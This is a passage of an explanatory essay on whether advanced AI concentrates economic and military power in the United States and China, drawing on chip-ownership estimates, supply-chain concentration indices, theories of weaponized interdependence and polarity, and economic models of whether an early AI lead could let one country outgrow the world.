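# Whether Advanced AI Concentrates Power in a Few States and Companies, and Whether It Leads to a US-China Two-Power Order

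## What it means for AI to concentrate power, and what would count as a two-power order

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may change which states and companies hold power, and over whom. Building the most capable systems takes so much money, electricity and specialised hardware that few organisations attempt it, and most of those that do are American or Chinese. Writers on international politics draw three claims from this. The first is that advanced AI concentrates economic and military power in a few states and companies. The second is that leading AI companies and their governments are merging, through contracts, vetoes, shareholdings or outright ownership. The third is that the world is splitting into an American bloc and a Chinese one, with other states relying on one or the other for technology, security or trade.

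The three are often true together, but any one could be true while the others are false. Anthropic is an example of concentration without a merger of firms and state. It is one of a handful of companies that build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In late 2025 and early 2026 it fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal takes the episode as proof that firms and the state have no settled balance between them.

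States and companies can merge without power becoming concentrated. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) recounts that until the 1970s, banks sent payment instructions abroad over public telegram and telex systems run by national telecommunications providers. In many countries the state and the company were nearly the same thing, but no single government ran the whole network. Blocs can also form while the decisive technology spreads. Britain and France, for example, built their own nuclear weapons during the Cold War and remained American allies. And if a single state held all the advanced AI, power would be completely concentrated, but there would be no second bloc.

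### What a frontier model needs

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters. To set them, engineers show the model huge quantities of text and other data, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjust the numbers slightly so that it does better, repeating this an enormous number of times. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there is so much of it that finishing in a reasonable time takes thousands of chips working together, each performing many calculations at once. A data centre houses, connects and cools the chips, and needs a large and steady supply of electricity. Training also requires money to pay for everything before the model earns anything, and people who know how to run the process without wasting months of it. Those people are scarce. By Segal's account, the United States attracts the most talented researchers, while China trains close to half of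 the world's top tier.

Running an AI model requires chips, just as training one does. Every answer uses some compute (processing capacity), so a country that wants AI throughout its hospitals, factories and army needs a lot of compute even if it never trains a model of its own.

How exposed a country is depends on where it gets each of these things. A government that rents a model over the internet can lose access overnight. A government that has bought chips keeps them, but the seller can refuse to sell it the next generation. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, and nobody can take them back once a user has copied them. The user still needs hardware to run the model, though, and the developer may never release a newer version.

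### Capability and leverage

"Power" here can mean capability, which is what a state has, such as its output, armed forces and stock of chips, or leverage, which is what it can get others to do. A state can have much more of one than the other. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) quotes the theorist Kenneth Waltz, who defines power as a kind of leverage in which the powerful agent affects others more than they affect it. Belgium, for example, has modest capabilities, but the organisation that carries most of the world's interbank payment messages has its headquarters near Brussels, so European law reaches a system that nearly every large bank uses.

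The standard account of how dependence turns into leverage goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Its central idea, which Hirschman called the influence effect, is that a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. The economist Barry Eichengreen notes that the book was almost forgotten but has recently come back into use.

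Suppose a large country buys 40 percent of a small neighbour's exports, and those goods make up 1 percent of the large country's imports. If trade stops, both lose, but the large country can hold out much longer because it has to replace a much smaller share of its trade. Its threat to stop trading is therefore believable, and the neighbour has reason to grant any concession that would hurt it less than losing the trade. The threat would have little force if the neighbour could sell the same goods elsewhere within a month at nearly the same price. A dependent state, in this sense, is one that cannot replace what a much stronger state supplies, so the stronger state can extract concessions by threatening to withhold it.

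In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman wrote that his earlier analysis had stopped too early. He added that the weaker side usually gives the relationship far more attention than the stronger side does, and may use that attention to escape its dependence. Dependence on American or Chinese AI could provoke the same effort.

Hirschman reasoned mostly about pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman look at whole networks. They argue that companies build networks for efficiency, without thinking about statecraft. Newcomers connect to the member that already has the most connections, because everyone else is there. A few hubs emerge that become hard to leave, because a user who leaves alone loses contact with all the others, and then a government notices that one of these hubs is in its jurisdiction.

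SWIFT, the bank-messaging cooperative near Brussels, is their main case. European and American banks set it up in 1973 partly because they feared becoming dependent on a rival system that the First National City Bank of New York was developing. In 1977, some 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it to send over 6.5 billion messages a year. The banks had avoided depending on the New York bank's system, but in doing so they created a far bigger hub that the United States and its European allies could later use for their own ends.

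Farrell and Newman distinguish two such uses: the panopticon effect, in which a state reads the information that passes through a hub, and the chokepoint effect, in which it shuts others out of the hub. More broadly, a chokepoint is any step in a supply chain that one or very few suppliers control and that buyers cannot replace quickly. To use either effect, a state needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to act. The United States had both in finance, provided its allies agreed. On the internet, it could oblige companies to hand over information but, when Farrell and Newman wrote, had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off. So a country may host every important AI company and still lack the legal means to use their position to pressure other countries. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, reduces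 the idea to a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had earlier held that dependence in such networks is largely mutual and that lopsided positions tend to even out as others fill the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves in the short to medium term. The history they recount gives the older view some support over longer periods. When Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables before the First World War, Germany set about developing wireless. Farrell and Newman also exempt ordinary commodities, which have many sellers and need no shared infrastructure. Their theory therefore probably fits some layers of AI well and others badly. The most advanced chips and the large rented data centres look more like hubs, while a published open-weight model that anyone can copy looks much more like a commodity than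 like SWIFT.

### One great power, two, or several

Scholars call a state a pole if it is so powerful that only other poles can match it. A unipolar system has one pole, a bipolar system two, and a multipolar system three or more. Scholars mostly agree on these definitions but disagree about which system exists now.

Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, tries to settle it by measurement. Her method starts from a list of states that historians agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990, checks which statistics reproduce that list, and then reads off how strong those states were beside the leading state of their day. They were often much weaker. According to the update in Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, the typical great power had only about 27 percent of the leader's GDP. Her comparison of China with the last challenger looks like this:

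| Share of the US figure | Soviet Union at its peak | China today |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 44% | 130% |
| GDP multiplied by GDP per person | 16% | 36% |
| Military spending | 100% | 32% |

The 130 percent figure holds only after adjusting for China's lower prices; at market exchange rates, the US economy is still larger. China meets Lind's threshold by either measure. It spends far less on its armed forces than the Soviet Union did, but this takes only about 2 percent of its GDP, compared with as much as 14 percent for the Soviet Union, so it could spend more. Russia and India fall below the threshold, while Germany and Japan have large enough economies but not the armed forces. Lind concludes that the world is bipolar.

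Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argue in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that the world is still unipolar. They accept that only the United States and China are candidates to be poles, but they think the American lead in technology, and the barriers to closing it, keep China from being a peer. They also find little balancing, meaning the alliances and arms build-ups with which states normally try to constrain the strongest state. Their test may miss newer forms of balancing, such as efforts to build a supply chain that the United States cannot interrupt. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2016) had already argued that counting poles is an irreparably flawed way to track shifts in power.

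Schweller (2026), in *A Meaningless but Stable Future*, sees "unbalanced bipolarity", with two poles of unequal weight alongside many lesser centres of decision and several emerging regional powers. Michael Beckley, in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of February 2026, describes one consolidated American sphere and contested space everywhere else, on the grounds that neither China nor Russia can control even its own neighbourhood. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* finds that the evidence points to "unbalanced multipolarity".

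Much of this disagreement is about how strong China must be to count as a second power. Lind asks whether China is strong enough to sustain a serious rivalry, Brooks and Wohlforth ask whether it is the equal of the United States, and Beckley asks whether it dominates a region. China could pass Lind's test and fail the other two, so these scholars could agree on the facts and still reach different conclusions. For AI, Lind's test seems the most useful starting point, because a rival can supply other states with chips and models, and shield them from American pressure, long before it matches the United States.

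Segal calls the AI world bipolar. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had about 15 percent. China therefore had 38 percent as many notable models as the United States and 20 percent as much cluster performance. In Lind's data, the middle half of historical great powers had between 17 and 45 percent of the leader's GDP. By that standard China was a pole in AI, though only narrowly in hardware, and Europe was not. Lind's range was made for economies, however, and may not apply to chips.

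### Four conditions for a two-power AI order

Two strong states do not yet make a two-power order in the sense of the two-bloc claim. That would take four things at once.

1. **Two states are far ahead of all others in AI.** The distance between the second and the third matters more here than the distance between the first and the second.
2. **Neither of the two can dominate the other.** They need not be equal, as the Soviet case shows. But neither can disarm the other, or force it to give way by withholding something it cannot replace.
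3. **Other states can neither build nor buy an adequate substitute for what the two supply.** "Adequate" carries a lot of weight. A model a year behind the frontier may be perfectly good for reading X-rays and no good at all for defending a power grid against an attacker with the newest one.
4. **Other states cannot deal freely with both sides.** If a country can buy chips from one and models from the other, and play them off against each other on price, it has two suppliers and belongs to no bloc.

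Lind's 2025 essay takes the firmest position on the last condition, arguing that under bipolarity, small countries near a superpower will have to choose a side. It cites American pressure on Panama over Chinese firms at the canal and on Venezuela over its ties with Beijing, and Lind expects China to do the same in East Asia. It is much less clear whether Brazil, India or Saudi Arabia would face the same choice as such neighbours. Lind reports that middle powers, influential states below the top rank, doubled their share of world output from about 15 percent in 1990 to about 30 percent in 2022.

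The conditions for a two-power order could fail in several ways. If either country pulled so far ahead that it could dictate terms to the other, it would become the single dominant state. If Europe, India or a coalition closed most of the distance to the leaders, there would be several powers. Segal writes that the middle powers hope to achieve this by gaining an edge in some part of the supply chain, but he suspects it may be unrealistic if models keep requiring enormous resources or begin to improve themselves. A third possibility is wide diffusion, in which the United States and China might still build the best models but would gain little leverage from their lead because good enough models had spread everywhere through trade, copying, theft or independent work.

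Companies could also come to outweigh states. US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He thinks the firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Reis cites the political economist Susan Strange, who argued that markets had become the masters of governments on many crucial issues, and adds that governments have reasons not to resist, since a powerful company at home adds to national power abroad. Farrell and Newman's work counts against this view, because a country can enforce its laws against a company that has premises, staff and assets there. If a company could successfully refuse its own government something the government badly wanted, that would be evidence that companies outweigh states.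 Refusing only foreign governments, with its own government's approval, would instead be evidence that company and state power had merged.

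## Who owns the chips and controls the supply chain

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's AI chips. These five American companies are called hyperscalers because each runs a very large fleet of data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the five held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share had fallen.

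Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses the revenue that Nvidia, AMD and other vendors report to estimate how many chips they have sold. It then divides those chips among buyers based on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Because chips differ greatly in speed, Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip, by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. By this measure, vendors had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025.

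Peak speed is a rough guide to what a chip can do, because running AI agents also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year on the group's index, which includes both factors, compared with 2.6-fold for raw speed. A country's share could look quite different on that index.

The bigger gap is in China's share, because the 5 percent leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that these amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The world total already includes them, because the vendors sold them to somebody. Counting the median estimate as China's would raise its share to about 9 percent, and counting the top of the range would raise it to about 13. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to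 China via Malaysia* found a trace of this trade in customs records, where China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The 5 percent also leaves out computers that Chinese companies rent abroad, which give them compute that could be cut off.

### Where the chips are

The May 2025 figures behind Segal's bipolar reading gave China a share three times as large, at 15 percent. They come from Epoch AI and group known clusters by location, regardless of owner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced the dataset, which held 500 systems. Epoch AI estimated that it covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance, and has since retired it. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat its totals for China as a lower bound because little is public about the country's computing infrastructure. But China's true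 share could be below 15 percent, because the dataset also missed many American clusters.

In October 2026 the group published a fuller count by location, using customs records and data on domestic production. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so trade records show much about where they end up. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China had about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many were slower models.

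| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Known clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Compute by destination since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | just over 5% |

The newer count weakens China's claim to be a pole in hardware. In the May 2025 figures, China was just inside Lind's range for historical great powers, which starts at 17 percent of the leader's level. It now has about 14 percent of the American total, just below that range. This doesn't rule China out, since a quarter of Lind's great powers were also below the range, but China is now further from parity with the United States.

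A foreign-owned data centre is exposed to two governments. The state where it stands can tax, inspect or seize it, and the state where its owner is headquartered can order the company to stop serving customers in the host country. Neither location nor ownership alone gives a government control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows that the two can differ widely. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. Activity in Vietnam accounts for four positions, and Vietnamese companies hold one.

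### Concentration from models to minerals

A company can own millions of finished chips without controlling any step in the long supply chain that produces more of them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these steps by scoring each one on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to assess mergers. The index is based on the sum of squared shares, which Hirschman, a theorist of trade dependence, introduced in 1945.

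The calculation is short: take each supplier's market share in percent, square it, and add up the results. A monopolist scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large suppliers far more weight than small ones. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, comes from only three firms: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The largest has about 57 percent. If the other two have 22 and 21 percent, the index is

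57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174,

which is the score Akimitsu reports. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, here about 2.4. US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step | Suppliers are | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | companies | about 1,150 | 8.7 | 19% |
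| Cloud services | companies | 1,410 | 7.1 | 63% (top three together) |
| High-bandwidth memory | companies | 4,174 | 2.4 | about 57% |
| Advanced packaging | companies | 8,100 | 1.2 | TSMC, 90% |
| Leading-edge lithography | companies | 10,000 | 1.0 | ASML, 100% |
| Gallium production | countries | 9,804 | 1.0 | China, 99% |

The Taiwanese company TSMC does nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip. Lithography machines print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. Refiners recover the metal gallium as a by-product of processing aluminium ore. Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest among AI developers, who get most of the public attention, and becomes severe closer to the physical inputs.

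That conclusion is right about lithography and packaging, but part of the increase comes from switching units. Akimitsu counts by company at the top of the table and by country for minerals. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so counting memory by country raises its figure from 4,174 to about 6,600.

The effect is larger for compute. Google owns about 25 percent and Meta about 10. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split the hyperscalers' remaining 36 percent evenly, the five companies contribute 625 + 100 + 432 = 1,157 points, below the 1,800 mark. Counted as a single American holding, their combined 71 percent contributes 5,041. The older shares by location give 75² + 15² = 5,850 before counting any other country.

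Customers who fear high prices should measure concentration by company, since Google and Microsoft compete for their business. But a foreign government that fears losing access should measure it by country, provided Washington can make US companies act together.

Frontier model releases are also much more concentrated by country than by organisation. Akimitsu's concentration index for the organisations releasing these models was only about 490 in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones 68, which gives a country-level index of roughly 4,000. Akimitsu's country-level figure for 2026 is higher, at 5,539, but it covers only 23 models released through July. These indices also weight every model equally, regardless of quality.

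The index has a more basic weakness for the question of a two-power order. It does not depend on who the leaders are, or even on whether there are two of them, so the shares themselves are more informative here. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, and American developers drew 33 percent. Those shares give a score of 5,445, close to the score for chips, although China leads on OpenRouter and the United States leads in chips. A single country with 76.5 percent of the chips and many tiny rivals would score 5,850, the same as the 75–15 split.

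OpenRouter also covers only a limited part of AI use, since it doesn't count people who use ChatGPT directly. Revenue figures support the opposite conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

### When a concentrated supplier has leverage

A supplier could exploit its position by raising the price or by refusing to sell. Akimitsu shows why raising the price hardly matters for minerals. An increase in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip that needs it, doubling its price adds about 0.1 percent to the chip's cost. But a manufacturer that cannot get any gallium cannot make the chip. China required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024,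 and the price outside China rose sharply.

How long such leverage lasts depends on how quickly buyers can build a substitute, which the index doesn't measure. Gallium and lithography score almost the same, but gallium seems easier to replace. Western refineries already process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product that contains gallium, but don't extract the gallium. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived, so a government that guaranteed a price could probably bring some production back within years. Rare earths are harder to replace because magnets made without them are about a tenth as strong. Replacing ASML would mean developing a machine that no other company makes.

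The United States looks less dominant when judged by where the supply chain is located than by who owns the chips. ASML is in the Netherlands, most of the memory comes from South Korean firms, and Taiwan fabricates 92 percent of leading-edge processors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes almost all AI computing power as dependent on a single Taiwanese foundry. The United States can restrict much of this supply only if other governments cooperate, just as it needed Europe's cooperation over SWIFT.

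China supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that go to US chipmakers and has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry 2026). The two countries depend on each other, but unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. In Hirschman's terms, this imbalance favours Washington, though an average can hide the fact that a shortage of one material can stop a factory.

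### Why so few companies build frontier models

The supply chain limits how many chips exist, and separate economic forces limit how many developers can use them at the frontier. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the standard economic account of these forces. A developer's largest cost is training, which it pays for before it has any customers and which costs the same however many it gains. If training costs $1 billion, that is $100 per user with 10 million users and $10 with 100 million. The larger developer can charge less, still earn more, and spend the extra money on the next model. In the published version, Korinek and Vipra warn of a possible natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

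Data and talent also help concentrate AI development in a few companies. A developer with more users sees more of what people ask for and where its model fails, which helps it improve the model and attract more users. Good researchers want to work where the compute is. Companies that own chips, data centres or popular software have an added advantage because they can build AI into products people already use.

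Yet the market Korinek and Vipra observed was fiercely competitive. In September 2023, their first draft described OpenAI's GPT-4 as having a clear technological lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. In a ranking based on people's choices between two models' answers, the leader was 37 points above the second model, which means a user would prefer the leader's answer about 55 percent of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

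Fierce competition can coexist with a drift towards concentration. If competition pushes prices down to running costs, no firm can recover the cost of training from sales, and only those with patient investors or another source of profit can stay in the market. Elon Musk's company xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough.

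Few governments could match the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft or Meta for long. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). That is up to about $740 billion in total, though some of it will go on things other than AI. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and a hardware cost of $7 billion, so $740 billion would buy the hardware for more than a hundred such machines. Across the whole industry, spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

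Spending is a poor guide to model quality. The Next Web (2026), reporting Stanford's figures in April, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, although American private investment in AI was 23 times China's. Those investment figures exclude state money, so the true ratio may be smaller. Even so, the United States' lead in capital has given it a much larger lead in chips than in measured model quality.

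### What spreads the capability

Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

If costs fall 13-fold a year, work that costs $1 million today will cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. Somebody who can spend only a hundredth as much per task as the leader would reach the leader's present score in a little under two years, but by then the leader will have a better model. Falling costs therefore spread the absolute benefits of AI very widely but do much less to help a state compete with a rival that has newer models. The estimate also concerns the cost of running models,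 and a country that can afford to run an existing model may still be unable to train a new one.

Open-weight models, which their developers cannot recall, spread capability more directly. China's 66 percent share of OpenRouter activity is therefore an awkward measure of Chinese power. Epoch AI notes that the hyperscalers' clouds host open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. When an American cloud company runs a Chinese model on its own chips for a customer in Brazil, the Chinese developer gains reputation and perhaps some influence over technical standards, but the American company is the one that can cut the customer off.

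OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, biology and robotics software, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts. Google and Meta use a good part of it for their older businesses, but other developers could still rent a lot of capacity if they could pay for it.

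Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a dependence that ownership figures alone don't show. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of its successor. A developer can have one of the best models in the world and still need a rival's permission to run it at scale. A government that wants to control frontier AI can therefore put pressure on at least two kinds of company, the developers and the owners of the compute they use, and the owners are easier to find.

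The spare capacity may not last. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total has tripled each year. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's computing power between them and that these growth rates continue. The two would then use 40 percent within two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. Once they used most of the world's supply, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if total spending more than doubled annually, from a base already near $1 trillion. Either the two developers slow down before then, or AI makes the economy grow fast enough to pay for their expansion.

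## Two economic models of whether an early lead in AI lasts

If AI makes economies grow fast enough to pay for that expansion, whoever leads at the start might pull further and further ahead. Technological leads have usually faded, though. Britain lost its lead in machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors as other countries copied, invested and caught up. Two recent models examine whether AI could break this pattern. Tom Davidson presents one in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative and tentative. Sytsma builds the other in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the US research organisation RAND, and runs it 4,000 times under different assumptions. Both models start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and then assume that machines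 take over physical work too.

### How a larger economy could pull away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, by a similar percentage each year, which keeps their relative sizes fixed. If the US economy is eight times as large as Britain's and both grow 3 percent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects AGI to change this because countries could then use their output to add labour. A rich country today can build more factories, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. Once machines can do the work, it can spend its output on chips and robots, which produce more output to spend on more chips and robots. The growth rate then rises as the economy grows. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

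The essay illustrates the idea with a simple formula:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the starting output, t is the time in years and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.05 and starting outputs of 2 and 1, two countries develop like this:

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
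|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10% | 1 | 5% | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 1.33 | 6.7% | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 100% | 1.82 | 9.1% | 11 |

In year 10 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible, so the curve can only describe a period before shortages of energy or materials, or the limits of technology, slow growth. In the same year the smaller economy reaches 2, where the larger one began. It follows the same path and stays ten years behind, but ten years of growth increase output far more late on the path than early on. Davidson gives a more realistic case in which an economy 50 percent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's 3 percent growth. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is enough for seven doublings, which makes the larger economy's output 128 times its rival's.

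### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

The formula treats each country as if it grew alone. Countries that trade share inputs, so Davidson argues that the formula should be applied to trading blocs instead. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, those producing the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Above that share, it also has a stronger bargaining position, because it can refuse any deal that would let the others keep up.

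Davidson cites Britain to show that one country might come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose from 1 percent to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. An eightfold gain on everyone else would raise the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the US about 73 percent of world output. China's ratio would rise from 1:4 to 8:4, giving it two-thirds. The analogy is loose because Britain's rise took 400 years, and the rest of the world's economy was still more than ten times the size of Britain's in 1900.

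A bloc of allies would start closer to a majority than the United States alone. Davidson's rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent. Losing just Australia would reduce the total to 49 percent, though the list leaves out South Korea and Taiwan. If the argument holds, an American government that wanted to outgrow its rivals would need its allies, and they could ask for something in return.

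But no country makes everything that growth requires. If the United States were cut off from the rest of the world, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson thinks a leader might accept the lost output from such a break. If the leader had more than half of world output and a sudden break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader's share would stay the same. It would soon recover the loss if its output doubled every year or faster. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten a break to win terms that keep it on course to outgrow the others.

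This example depends on both sides losing the same proportion of their output, and Hirschman's work on trade gives good reason to doubt that they would. If the leader started with 60 percent of world output and lost two-thirds of it, while the others lost half of their 40 percent, each side would have 20 percent of the original total and the leader would no longer have a majority. The United States could easily be the side that loses more, because it relies on Taiwanese and Dutch suppliers for its most advanced chips.

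Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. A leader can overcome the other objections by growing beyond the halfway mark or by bearing a temporary loss. Copying weakens the mechanism itself, because a follower that can adopt the leader's discoveries for much less than they cost to make no longer depends only on its own output to grow. Japan and China both grew far faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce by announcing o1 and publishing one graph. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its output, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

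To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. Such a sale benefits the seller and the buyer, but it also teaches the buyer's country how to make the product, and the seller doesn't bear the resulting harm. The leading country would be banning trades that raise its GDP today to protect its share of world GDP later.

Davidson also expects a lot of diffusion by default, because AI labour is most useful in combination with factories, raw materials and physical human labour, most of which are outside the United States. In the essay's example, American AI instructs workers in German factories how to build better machines and robots. Those robots, and the ones they build in turn, are located in Germany. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, but if several competed, the German firms might keep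 most of them. A ban on selling AI labour abroad would lose American companies a lot of revenue, and their customers might switch to Chinese companies.

Copying could still be too slow to matter. If the leader's AI invents things a hundred times faster than before while its rivals rely on human engineers, each product will be obsolete before the rivals finish taking it apart. Spying would also be harder once machines do most of the secret research. This argument assumes that the rivals lack comparable AI. In early 2026, Chinese models were close behind American ones on published measures, which would give China good tools for copying. But a lag of a few months would matter much more if progress became a hundred times faster.

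Davidson describes two ways a leader might block diffusion. In the first, a small group seizes power in the United States, uses obedient AI to run the government, and forbids trades that help others. In the second, which Davidson considers more likely, the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. If China took the lead in AI, a Chinese bloc could do the same.

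A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would also set a precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy break away and outgrow the other 49, nothing obvious stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the other 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to break away at all. Davidson answers that some groups will take the risk, that AI might help members make binding promises, that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a national government can stop part of its own economy from splitting off. The last answer seems the strongest, but it works only within a single country, and no country has half of world output today.

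Even a leader that outgrew everyone would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others would then catch up. But the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson leaves open whether a state with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources. The essay concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, but that nobody knows whether it would make that effort.

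An appendix covers the same race for a single company. The company would need to gain a monopoly on frontier AI, and then acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before any competitor matched its AI. The world's capital is worth about $400 trillion. Suppose the company started with $1 trillion, roughly what the whole AI industry now spends on chips and data centres in a year, and had nine months before a competitor caught up. It would have to double its holdings every month, which would bring them to $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI arrives. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight years to pass $400 trillion.

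A later edit to the essay raises the odds somewhat, on the grounds that the race would really start after AI had rapidly improved its own software, when industry could grow faster. The essay concludes that a company could conceivably do it but probably won't. It is easier for a company than for a country to refuse trades that help its competitors, but the company's government would have strong reasons to intervene, since that much industry could also produce weapons.

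### The RAND model

Davidson leaves copying out of the growth formula and treats it as something that might make the formula fail. Sytsma includes copying in the equations and can therefore show how much of it is needed to close a gap.

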